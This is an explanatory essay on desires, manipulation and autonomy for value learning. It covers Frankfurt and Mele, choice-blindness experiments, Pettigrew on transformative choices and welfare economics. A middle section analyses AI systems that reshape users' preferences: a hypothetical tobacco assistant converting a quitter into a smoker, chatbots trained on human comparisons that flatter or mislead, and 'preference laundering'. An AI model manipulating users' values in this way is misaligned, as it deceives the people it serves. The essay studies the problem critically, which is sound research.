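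It is less clear which weaknesses the model should treat as fixed. Sušnik argues that the squash player does have a reason to shake hands, because he can deliberate and is merely failing to. On this view, his anger is an obstacle to remove and does not cancel the reason. Ana's 90 percent may likewise partly reflect a failure to use an ability she has. If the model takes the figure as given, it leaves out the option of trying harder to resist, even if trying would work. It could instead include trying as a fourth option, with its own estimated chance of success, but Ana's past behaviour may be poor evidence of that chance if she has never really tried.

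## Endorsement produced by manipulation

A manipulator can change what someone wants without improving them. If a manipulator can give Ana a craving, they can presumably also make her glad to have it. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, she would then have no conflict between her first-order and second-order desires. A value model that gave full weight to every desire she endorsed would give full weight to this craving, even though someone else had produced it.

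Manipulation or oppression may distort people's judgments about their desires as much as the desires themselves. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes this as a common objection to theories that base self-government on second-order endorsement. Some philosophers respond with a history condition, which requires that a desire or its endorsement arose in an acceptable way.

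### Beth's new values

The best-known example comes from Alfred Mele. *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson 2018) quotes a retelling. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but prefers other pursuits and does only as much work as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has psychologists find out which values drive Ann. Neuroscientists then copy those values into Beth and erase any that compete with them. Beth is now as devoted as Ann, and when she reflects on her way of life, she fully endorses it.

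Ann and Beth have the same relevant desires and endorse them in the same way, so a theory based only on how a person's present desires fit together can't distinguish them. Yet most people would say that Ann's devotion is her own and that Beth's, at least at first, is not.

Frankfurt accepted that his theory treats manipulated and unmanipulated endorsement alike. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes his reply that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt required only that the desire also fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. This is less strange than it sounds, because nobody chooses the values they start out with. A person may owe her devotion to strict parents, and a critic has to explain why parents are an acceptable cause of it when manipulative neuroscientists are not.

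Matheson argues that people judge cases like Beth's the same way when a force without intentions, rather than a manipulator, causes the change. If so, Beth isn't blameless just because she has become somebody else's puppet. Interference with her brain doesn't explain it either. If the neuroscientists had removed only a few of her childhood memories and she later sent someone a rude email, it would still be her fault.

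Mele prefers cases that emphasise what the manipulators destroy. A woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind, and one night manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer. He argues that she isn't responsible for what she does next if four things are true:

- For years, her old values left no room even for a desire to act this way.
- She was responsible for having those values.
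- Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly reversed them.
- The new values either leave her unable to hold back or supply the only motives she has for holding back.

This explains the difference between parents and neuroscientists better than the puppet does, because Ann's parents didn't overwrite an earlier Ann who had made herself different. However, Mele and Frankfurt are arguing about responsibility, while a value model is meant to represent what is good for a person. Even if the new killer were fully to blame for her crimes, helping her commit them might not be good for her.

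### Whether the person would have resisted

In 1991, John Christman proposed a history condition that applies directly to desires. As quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), it holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. The lack of resistance must also not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

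Beth fails Christman's test because she liked her old life and would have resisted the neuroscientists. Ana might pass it. If she started smoking at nineteen because her friends smoked, and would not have minded if someone had pointed this out, her craving is her own by that test, even though she now disowns it.

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, conceded two problems. First, what someone would have done had they paid attention can depend on irrelevant accidents, such as whether Ana had a sore throat that week. This is a version of the problem with ideal selves, since paying attention to a process may change it. Second, a person's attitude to a desire can differ from their attitude to its history. For example, Christman might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods.

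He later revised the test. As Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009) describes the new version, a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on it in light of how it arose. This handles the piano case, since a grateful player can decide that the lessons were worth it. But Weimer objects that the person's present psychology determines the result. Suppose Beth reads a full report of what the dean did. She now cares about hard work above almost everything, so she may well thank him. The original test avoids this problem by relying on how Beth would have reacted before the neuroscientists changed her values.

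A good history may not be enough by itself to make a desire autonomous. In Mele's example, as Weimer retells it, an addiction specialist named Alice deliberately addicts herself to heroin for research. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to stop, but can't. Her desire for heroin developed autonomously, yet she is now stuck with it. In Mele's fuller theory, someone possesses a value inauthentically if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacity to assess and revise their values and left them practically unable to shed it. Beth meets both conditions if her devotion has become so central that she judges everything else by it.

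### Agents with no past

Philosophers who side with Frankfurt can object that a being might have values of its own without any history. Mele imagines Athena, who is magically created as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and who can drop any of them immediately. If she keeps her values, they seem to be hers from the first moment. Athena would then be a counterexample to the claim that a person's values are their own only if they have the right kind of past.

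Mele replies that a history condition can be negative. It can require that a person lack a certain kind of past, such as one in which manipulators reversed their values, without requiring any past at all. Athena satisfies this condition and Beth doesn't. Mele leaves open whether Athena is possible, since Donald Davidson's theory implies that a creature that suddenly came into existence would have no thoughts yet. He therefore adds another example, in which scientists grow a body for years without waking it and then give it a copy of a living person's psychology for one minute.

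Positive conditions have another problem. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that responsible people must see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame, and must have come to this view in an appropriate way. In an example from Mele, Phil believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief one night, and the next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny him credit for this work because of how he acquired that one belief.

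Mele's four-part condition doesn't cover young children. They have no long-standing values for which they are responsible, so the condition wouldn't apply if manipulators turned a kind boy into a bully overnight. Michael McKenna thinks a child's first values are a matter of luck anyway. Mele still finds it unfair to blame the boy, because the boy had shaped his earlier values a little by learning from what he did, and would probably not have been unkind without the manipulators. A value learner with young users would need a condition that covers such cases, because children are easy to influence and have few settled values to compare new ones against.

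### Sour grapes

Preferences can also adjust without a manipulator. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously alter to suit the options they have, and argued that such adaptation undermines autonomy.

Ana could come to endorse her craving in this way. After five failed attempts to quit, she might start to think non-smokers are dull and be glad she isn't one. Her second-order desire would then match her craving, but only because the craving was too hard to change.

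In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that such preferences are a problem but finds his explanation incomplete. Colburn argues that they are a problem because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox can't think "I despise these grapes because I can't have them" and go on despising them in the same way. Colburn argues that the fox has not decided on such a preference for himself. Covert influence also includes manipulation that works only as long as the victim doesn't know about it. But it doesn't include Beth's brainwashing if she can read the report on it and remain devoted to her work.

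Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that reflective endorsement distinguishes these from the bad ones. On this view, there is nothing wrong with the preference of a pianist who took up teaching after a career-ending injury and, on reflection, loves it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies to Colburn that he has not shown anything wrong with covertly formed preferences.

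Bruckner's test seems right for the pianist, and it may also work for Ana. If she recalled her five attempts and asked whether she would still be glad to smoke if quitting were easy, her contentment might not last. But the test depends on a capacity for reflection that adaptation has not altered. Beth would pass it easily, because her manipulators also supplied the values she reflects with.

### Defending choices nobody made

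No neuroscientist can do to anyone what the dean's team did to Beth, but psychologists have used conjuring tricks to produce small, temporary versions of the effect. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed participants a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, the experimenter had secretly given them the photograph they had turned down.

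Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of the manipulated trials. Even including suspicions they reported afterwards, they detected no more than 26 percent of the switches. In the other trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

Later experiments tested moral and political opinions, which people might be expected to know better. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a paper survey that covertly reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued clearly for the opposite of the view they had given minutes before. In *How the Polls Can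 Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues used the same method during a Swedish election campaign, altering answers so that participants appeared to favour the other political bloc. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent accepted the altered overall score as their own.

Some participants in experiments that secretly alter people's answers may have noticed the change and kept quiet out of politeness. Politeness is a less plausible explanation for the results in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), by Strandberg and colleagues. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, but their attitudes had still shifted towards the false answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for the altered answers.

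These studies concern faces and policies, not desires about desires, and no participant lost a whole system of values. But they show that a sincere and fluent defence of a view is weak evidence that the person held it beforehand. They also cast doubt on using interviews to strengthen endorsement data. If a value learner misrecorded Ana's answer and asked her to justify it, doing so could help bring her to hold the view it had recorded.

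### Actions that change what a person will approve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced a formal model of a system that can affect the preferences by which people judge it. An ordinary decision process has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version adds a parameter $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which determines how the person scores things at that moment. An action can change both the world and the person:

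$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same event can now have several scores, one for each state of mind, so someone has to choose which $\theta$ does the scoring. Three simple choices, for a process of $H$ steps, are

$$\text{initial: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0} \qquad \text{current: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t} \qquad \text{final: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}$$

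where each $R$ applies to what happens at step $t$.

Suppose Ana has quit smoking and now has the ranking she used to wish for, with abstaining at 8 and smoking at 2. A tobacco company's assistant has two evenings with her and three possible plans. The first is to leave her alone, in which case she would abstain on both evenings. The second is to show her films on the first evening that turn her overnight into a contented smoker, who scores smoking at 10 and abstaining at 6. She would abstain on the first evening and smoke on the second. The third is to press cigarettes on her on both evenings. She would hate this at the time, but by the end of the second evening she would have become the same contented smoker.

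| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ana alone | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Show films, then let her smoke | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Press cigarettes on her both evenings | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Each scoring method favours a different plan. Carroll and colleagues find approximate counterparts of these methods in existing systems. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time score by current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A system that optimises a reward model fitted once at the start may score by initial preferences. Standard chatbot training on human comparisons resembles scoring by final preferences, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

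Initial preferences look safest in the table only because Ana had already quit smoking. If the assistant had first learned her preferences when she was a contented smoker, it would try to keep her smoking, even if she later changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. Their example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, who has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

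They compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Under their own proposal, for example, a plan is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every state of mind the person could reach. The original Ana scores doing nothing at 16 and the other two plans at 10 and 4, so both fail. The rule gives the right answer here, but it would also stop an assistant from helping a smoker to quit if she was content to smoke, however grateful she might be afterwards.

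They also point out that the mathematics may not show which influence is legitimate. If the table were about going to the opera instead of smoking, every number could stay the same, but many people would think the third plan had done Ana a favour.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) applies this worry to chatbots that learn what individual users want. Such a chatbot could gradually shift users' wishes towards commercially or politically useful ones while appearing to serve the users. The paper calls this "preference laundering", nearly the opposite of what Goodin meant by laundering.

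### Judging a whole course of events by its end

Kanwal and Tran build on this model. Their *Constructive Alignment* treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and tries to regulate it. A system should improve the person's well-being over the whole course of events, $\tau$, as best it can estimate it, but only by means that satisfy several constraints. The one closest to Frankfurt's idea is reflective endorsement:

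$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the person's state of mind at the end. $D_{\text{refl}}$ is large if, looking back, they would prefer that some readily available change had been made, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is how much of this dissatisfaction the designer tolerates. This is meant to rule out actions that please people at the time but that they later regret.

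The constraint alone would allow a successful manipulation. After two evenings of cigarettes, Ana gives those evenings 20 points and would change nothing, so her dissatisfaction is zero. After the films, she gives her two evenings 16 points and wishes she had smoked on the first evening too, which would have added 4 points. If the designer tolerates at most 3 points of dissatisfaction, the constraint excludes the films and allows the cigarettes. The films are excluded only because Ana's new self regrets abstaining on the first evening.

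Kanwal and Tran supplement this constraint with inner coherence, which limits how much a person's layers of preference conflict over time. This gives little protection against a manipulator who changes every layer, because the layers then no longer conflict, and the faster the change, the less conflict there is to count.

Bounded influence is more useful. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the gap at any time and the sum of the gaps. If the baseline is leaving Ana alone and the distance between two rankings is the sum of the differences in their scores, her conversion moves her 8 points on smoking and 2 on abstaining, or 10 in total. A limit of 5 on the gap would exclude both of the company's plans, but it would also exclude a clinic that helped her quit in the first place, because that would have moved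 her the same 10 points in the other direction. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit addiction, and they suggest a human tutor as the baseline for educational systems. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which changes would be improvements.

Another constraint, epistemic integrity, rules out systems expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which someone's preferences depend. It would exclude films that claimed smoking was harmless, but perhaps not films that only made it look glamorous. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines harmful manipulation as influencing decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. Films that glamorize smoking can do this without making false statements.

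The last constraint favours keeping people's future options open when the system is unsure what they want. This would count against nicotine, which makes later choices harder, and it resembles Mele's concern about values a person can no longer shed. But the protection weakens as the system grows more confident about someone's preferences, and the contented Ana's preferences would be very easy to infer.

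None of these constraints depends on whether Ana would have resisted the change when it began. A designer could add Christman's original test and keep a dated record of what she wanted before the assistant started, since the choice-blindness experiments suggest that she might not remember it. The quitter would have refused both the films and the cigarettes. But giving her earlier self a veto over every change would bring back reward lock-in, and a contented smoker could use the same veto to avoid becoming someone who is glad to have quit.

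## Endorsing values one does not yet hold

A rule that let Ana's earlier self veto every change in her values would also block changes that people choose for themselves. Many new parents come to care more about their child than about friends, work or sleep. Nobody manipulated them, but they had to decide whether to have a child before they held the values they now use to judge that decision.

### Why the pay-off is unknown

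The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the term "transformative experience" in a 2014 book and applied it to parenthood in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). Such an experience teaches someone what a thing is like, which they could learn only by going through it, and also changes what they care about most. Having a first child usually does both, while trying Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, teaches someone a new taste but leaves their priorities the same.

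Paul compares a prospective parent with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Until then, she can't tell whether seeing it will delight or terrify her.

Expected utility theory requires a value for each outcome. Paul argues that if Ana wants to decide by what having a child would be like for her, she has no value to put into the calculation. Special rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. For example, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad requires no probabilities, but it still requires values. Paul concludes that Ana can't rationally choose either to have a child or to remain childless on this basis.

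The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) replies that many people have helped look after younger relatives, that parents considering a second child already know a good deal, and that people are similar enough to learn from each other. Paul thinks looking after someone else's baby is too different from having one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she adds that anyone with similar enough experience has already been through the transformation. This reply protects her definition but means that fewer people face the problem.

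*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) treats the value of an experience one has not had as an uncertain quantity, to which one can assign probabilities. Suppose 10 percent of parents score parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. If Ana has no reason to think she is unusual, she can use these percentages as her probabilities. Parenthood then has an expected value of −0.8 for her, even though she does not know what it is like.

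Paul objects that someone who decides this way is ignoring her own feelings. Her example is Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the statistics. Pettigrew answers that Sally uses other people's reports as evidence about what her own values will be, so she isn't deferring to theirs. That seems right, though the evidence may be poor. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that figures for all parents may not hold for parents like Sally, and argues that Sally therefore doesn't know her own odds. This is a reason to look for better figures, but people reasonably act on rough odds in other serious matters, such as choosing a medical treatment.

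### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul proposes that Ana ask whether she wants to find out what the new life is like and who she will become. She can know that she wants this without knowing what she will find.

Pettigrew finds this arbitrary. Novelty is one of many things Ana cares about, and if she may set the others aside, she could just as well decide on moral or aesthetic grounds alone. *Choosing to be changed* adds that the proposal, taken alone, leaves out moral reasons and the person's practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments under which they value themselves.

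The proposal also gives little help when both options would be transformative, as in a choice between having a child and joining a monastery. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that it provides no way to value one discovery above another. Going to prison would also be a discovery, and Ana presumably wants a reason to prefer parenthood that does not apply equally to prison.

### Weighing present and future selves

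Even if Ana knew exactly how she would feel as a parent, she would still have to decide whether to judge by her present values or her later ones. Suppose parenthood scores 3 by her present values but would score 9 by the values she would have as a parent. Suppose also that childlessness scores 6 now and would still score 6 if she stayed childless.

| | Ana now | Ana later |
|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 3 | 9 |
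| Stays childless | 6 | 6 |

Pettigrew considers using second-order preferences to settle the choice, so that Ana should have the child if she wishes she preferred parenthood. But her second-order preferences may change along with her first-order ones. She might be content with her preference for childlessness today, and equally content with the opposite preference once she is a parent. Appealing to third-order preferences raises the same question again. Like Stanovich, Pettigrew denies that higher-order preferences automatically override lower-order ones when they conflict.

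He also rejects scoring each moment by the values Ana has at that moment, an approach that resembles the rule Carroll and colleagues call current preferences. He objects that this would make people give up their values too easily. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between joining the police and working in conservation. Police work would suit the values she would acquire as an officer very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. Under this rule, she should join the police, however drastically her values would change.

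Pettigrew instead scores each outcome by a weighted average of the values that the person has at different times in that outcome:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P_a(s) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a,s)$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is the probability of the course of events $s$ if she chooses $a$, $U_{s,i}$ is her utility function at time $i$ in $s$, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1 for each $s$. If Ana's later self gets a weight of $w$ and her present self gets the rest, parenthood scores $3(1-w) + 9w$, or $3 + 6w$, while childlessness scores 6. Parenthood is therefore better when $w$ exceeds 0.5. The 9 can be an average, for instance if she has a three-in-four chance of scoring parenthood at 12 and a one-in-four chance of scoring it at 0.

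This calculation needs a stricter common scale than the rules for weighing Ana's craving against the ranking she wishes she had, because it requires a shared zero point as well as a shared unit. Each of those rankings included scores for both options, so adding a constant to every score in one of them did not change the result. Here the future parent scores only parenthood. Adding 3 points to her whole scale turns the 9 into a 12 and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to one third, even though her preferences are the same.

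The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the only outcome of adopting is becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If the outcomes distinguish an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1, because the person's later selves care a great deal about which she is.

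### What fixes the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality imposes few strict limits on the weights. In a later article for Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he compares a person to a group of selves in which the current one decides for everyone and will eventually hand over that power. Ana must give her future selves some weight because her decision affects them, but she may somewhat favour her present self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul's objection that this treats Ana's future self as a third party, when the difficulty is seeing that self as Ana.

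The preferences of past selves may count too. Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and wanted her to go to university. Roshni may reasonably let that wish tip a close decision. Likewise, if parenthood and childlessness tie at 6 points each, Ana might give some weight to her twenty-year-old self, who wanted children and worked long hours to pay for the training that now earns Ana her living.

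Pettigrew counts such sacrifices among the connections between selves that can justify giving a self more weight, along with shared memories, beliefs and values. But if shared values matter a lot, the weights will favour staying the same. The more parenthood would change Ana's values, the less her future self would count, while an older, childless Ana with her current values would count almost fully.

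### Selves that exist only because of the choice

Ana-the-parent will exist only if Ana has a child, so it may seem circular to count her approval as a reason to have one. The worry is most serious when the change is extreme. Suppose joining a cult scores 3 by Ana's present values but 100 by the values she would have as a member. Even if her future self had a weight of only 4 percent, joining would score 6.88, more than the 6 for staying out.

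Giving no weight to future selves that depend on the choice would block the argument for joining the cult. But it would also exclude the older, childless Ana, who will exist only if Ana doesn't have a child. If neither of Ana's future selves counts, she must decide entirely by her present values, and her only reasons to change those values would be ones they already supply.

Another of Pettigrew's examples shows why it matters that each outcome has its own future self. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange that child for the healthier one she could have had.

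Her future gladness is a bad reason to conceive now, because she would love the other child too. Suppose she scores conceiving now at 2 and waiting at 8 by her present values, and would later score her life at 9 with either child. Pettigrew's formula then favors waiting as long as her present self has any weight. The cult is harder to exclude by this kind of comparison, because Ana would not become similarly devoted to anything if she stayed out. A designer would need a further test of how the new values arise, such as a history condition.

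### Aspiration

In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) argue that many transformative experiences develop gradually. Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work toward new values over time. She thinks even parenthood often fits this description, because prospective parents may spend years thinking and learning about it. Parenthood looks like a sudden change partly because a birth happens on a particular date.

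Suppose a student signs up for a class on classical music. Symphonies bore her, but she suspects that they contain something worth loving. She can't yet say what it is, and reading about it won't teach her to hear it, so she lacks more than the facts that an informed desire would require. Callard would call her reasons for going to class proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and aimed at a good of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The student expects to understand later why the class was worth taking. This lets her act rationally without knowing what she will gain, and it gives her a reason to choose this discovery over others.

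Pettigrew describes Giang as entirely serious but wishing he valued frivolity a little more, like his friend Gail. This is a second-order desire, and Giang has a fairly clear idea of the balance he wants. The student's wish to love classical music is not simply a second-order desire, because she doesn't know which desire she is trying to acquire. She may think she wants to be moved by grand tunes, and find after a year that she loves the way a composer develops four notes.

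A second-order desire can also exist without aspiration. Frankfurt's physician, for example, wanted to crave a drug that he didn't think was worth valuing. Someone might also want to like symphonies to impress a colleague, and would be satisfied with a pill that produced the taste overnight. That reason would disappear if the colleague moved away, whereas the music student's reason is supposed to lie in the music.

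Someone who prefers Frankfurt's vocabulary could reply that people often want things under vague descriptions. The student may want to love whatever her teacher loves in this music, which is a second-order desire. If she also believes that the music deserves that love, the physician and the social climber no longer look like counterexamples. This reply explains a good deal, but a fixed second-order desire still leaves out how her aim develops. She treats her present idea of it as provisional and expects her later self to correct it.

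### Backsliding and pretence

People who aspire to new values often still act on their old ones. White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologising when she isn't in the wrong but still does it when a conversation gets tense. White distinguishes how a person thinks of themselves from how the world appears to them, including which actions seem called for. Samantha has changed her view of herself, but tense situations still seem to her to call for an apology.

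White also describes four versions of a man who agrees to stay late at work on the night of a family event he had promised to attend:

| | Recognises that work dominates his life | Might say "That's not who I am" | Tries to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ignorant | No | Yes | No |
| Resigned | Yes | No | No |
| In denial | Partly | Yes | No |
| Aspiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four make the same choice that night, and three of them might describe themselves in the same words. The man in denial uses those words to avoid changing, while the aspirant uses them to renew a commitment. The aspirant also admits that overwork is still part of who he is, which makes it easier for him to change. For White, a person can sincerely aspire to a value before his behaviour matches it. But an observer couldn't identify the aspirant from the choice or the statement.

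### Representing an aspirant

A value model of the music student must include her present ranking and several candidates for the ranking she is working toward, each with a probability. Suppose she is equally likely to come to love opera or chamber music. An opera season ticket would score 10 if she comes to love opera and 2 if she doesn't, for an average of 6. A chamber music ticket has the same average. A mixed season would score 7 either way, so it is the best choice for now. The opera ticket becomes better once the probability that she will love opera exceeds 62.5 percent.

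The model should also allow that she may never come to love either. White notes that aspirants may decide that their aims were naive or not worth the sacrifice. A designer who stored her original goal as a fixed target would keep sending her to concerts after she had sensibly given up.

The model also needs a record of effort. A music service that learned only from what she plays would count every skipped symphony as a dislike and soon stop suggesting symphonies. Asking her what she would like to come to enjoy would give the service a target, but someone in denial or someone who wants to seem cultured could give the same answer. Her behavior over several months is more informative, such as whether she returns to a difficult piece or goes back to class after missing a few weeks.

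The same goes for the man who works late. If he never used to leave on time and now does so four evenings in ten, a model fitted to his recent choices would still rank work first, but a dated record would show the change. Effort isn't conclusive either, since a teenager may practise the piano every day only because her parents insist, and someone with two jobs may have a sincere aspiration but no free evenings to pursue it. If the music student stops going to concerts for several months, the service would do better to ask her why than to infer that she has lost interest.

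## Choices, mistakes and true preferences in welfare economics

Economists usually rely on people's choices to judge whether a policy makes them better off, but inconsistent choices make it hard to tell what people prefer. For example, a man might stay late at work on six evenings in ten and leave on time on the other four. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2022) mentions an experiment in which workers picked an apple or a chocolate bar to receive at noon a week later. Their choices depended on whether the researchers asked early or late in the afternoon. An employer who wanted to order the better snack for them would have to decide which choices to follow.

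### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, extend their earlier work on hot and cold states in addiction to inconsistent choices of any kind. They divide each choice situation into a menu, $X$, and a frame, $d$. The frame is a feature such as a default or the time of day, which may change what someone chooses but which the economist doesn't count as part of the options. An option $x$ is unambiguously better than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

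$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in which } X \text{ contains both}$$

Here $C(X,d)$ is the set of options that the person is willing to choose from that menu in that frame.

Suppose Ana can smoke, chew gum or abstain. She smokes when she can smell tobacco, abstains when she can't, and never chews gum if she has another option. Smoking and abstaining are both unambiguously better than gum, but neither ranks above the other, because she sometimes chooses each when the other is available. An economist could therefore advise against making Ana chew gum, but couldn't say whether a smoking ban would help or harm her.

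Bernheim and Rangel accept this kind of gap. They prove that $P^*$ has no cycles, so a series of changes that each count as an improvement under $P^*$ can't return Ana to where she started. They also prove that any ranking that settles more comparisons than $P^*$ must contradict some of the person's choices.

However, the definition is very sensitive to slips. Under the formula engineers use to fit reward models, Ana would occasionally smoke even if she chose by the ranking she wishes she had, and after one such cigarette the definition would no longer rank abstaining above smoking. Bernheim and Rangel assume the economist already has a theory of what Ana is willing to choose in each situation. In practice, someone has to dismiss a few of her choices as noise before applying the method.

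It is also unclear whether a craving belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel don't count hunger as part of the frame, since a meal is a different experience for a hungry person. They suggest asking whether a feature would remain if somebody else made the decision. A default wouldn't, but Ana would still crave a cigarette if her doctor decided whether she could have one. By that test, a craving looks at least partly like hunger. Smoking could then be better for Ana when she has the craving and abstaining better when she doesn't, without any inconsistency. Bernheim and Rangel expect economists to disagree about what belongs to the frame, and think their method at least helps to identify where they disagree.

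### Who may delete a choice, and on what evidence

Abstaining becomes unambiguously better than smoking if the economist deletes the choices Ana made when she could smell tobacco, and the ranking reverses if the economist deletes her other choices instead. Someone could defend either deletion, since people may judge a cigarette more wisely from a distance or may appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the economist can't decide which choices to delete from the choices alone.

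They allow economists to exclude choices from the analysis, but want the reasons stated openly. The evidence should show that the person misunderstood the available options or their consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be run over. An economist might also test what someone knew, ask whether they overlooked something, or use a brain scan that shows damage to their vision. If the evidence is weak, the economist can exclude the choice provisionally and report the results with and without it.

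Bernheim and Rangel argue that drug cues meet this standard. In their account, repeated use disrupts a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so a user's choices near those cues rest on faulty information. They would judge the user's welfare by choices made in other conditions, such as commitments made in advance.

This supports deleting Ana's cued choices only if the smell of tobacco misleads her. Robinson and Berridge's work suggests that a cue can strengthen an urge without making someone expect more pleasure. If Ana knows how the cigarette will taste and what it will do to her lungs, she has not misunderstood her options. A footnote in *Beyond Revealed Preference* also allows evidence of impairments that stop people from carrying out "desired courses of action". But Ana desires both to smoke and to abstain, so the economist would first have to know which desire to go by.

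Bernheim and Rangel reject the idea that Ana could settle the matter herself by choosing on Monday morning which of her later choices should count. That decision would itself be a choice made at a distance from the cigarette, so it can't show whether such choices are the better guide. Giving it priority would be a further judgment, which she could support only with a choice about that choice, and so on without end. Watson raises a similar objection to second-order volitions.

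Counting choices doesn't identify a person's true preference either. Suppose Ana abstains at home, at the gym and at her sister's flat, and smokes only on the balcony, but spends seven evenings in ten there. Smoking is her more common choice if the economist counts evenings, but not if the economist counts places. She may also think most clearly in an unusual situation.

### A true ranking with errors added

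Many economists instead assume that people have a stable ranking that their choices reveal imperfectly. In 2008 John Beshears and three coauthors distinguished the preferences that explain people's choices from their "normative" preferences, which represent their actual interests. They expected the two to differ most when people passively accept a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience with the choice, see a lot of marketing, or trade off the present against the future. Smokers, for example, have often faced at least the last two of these conditions.

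In the simplest version, the observed preference is the true preference plus an error that depends on the frame. Suppose Ana's choices put smoking 4 points ahead on the balcony, where she can smell tobacco, and abstaining 6 points ahead at home, where she can't. The two frames differ by 10 points. Her true preference may be for abstaining by 6 points, with all the error on the balcony. It may equally be for smoking by 4 points, with all the error at home, because posters about lung disease there have frightened her. Both fit her choices perfectly, so the economist must assume that one of the frames is free of error, or find other evidence that it is.

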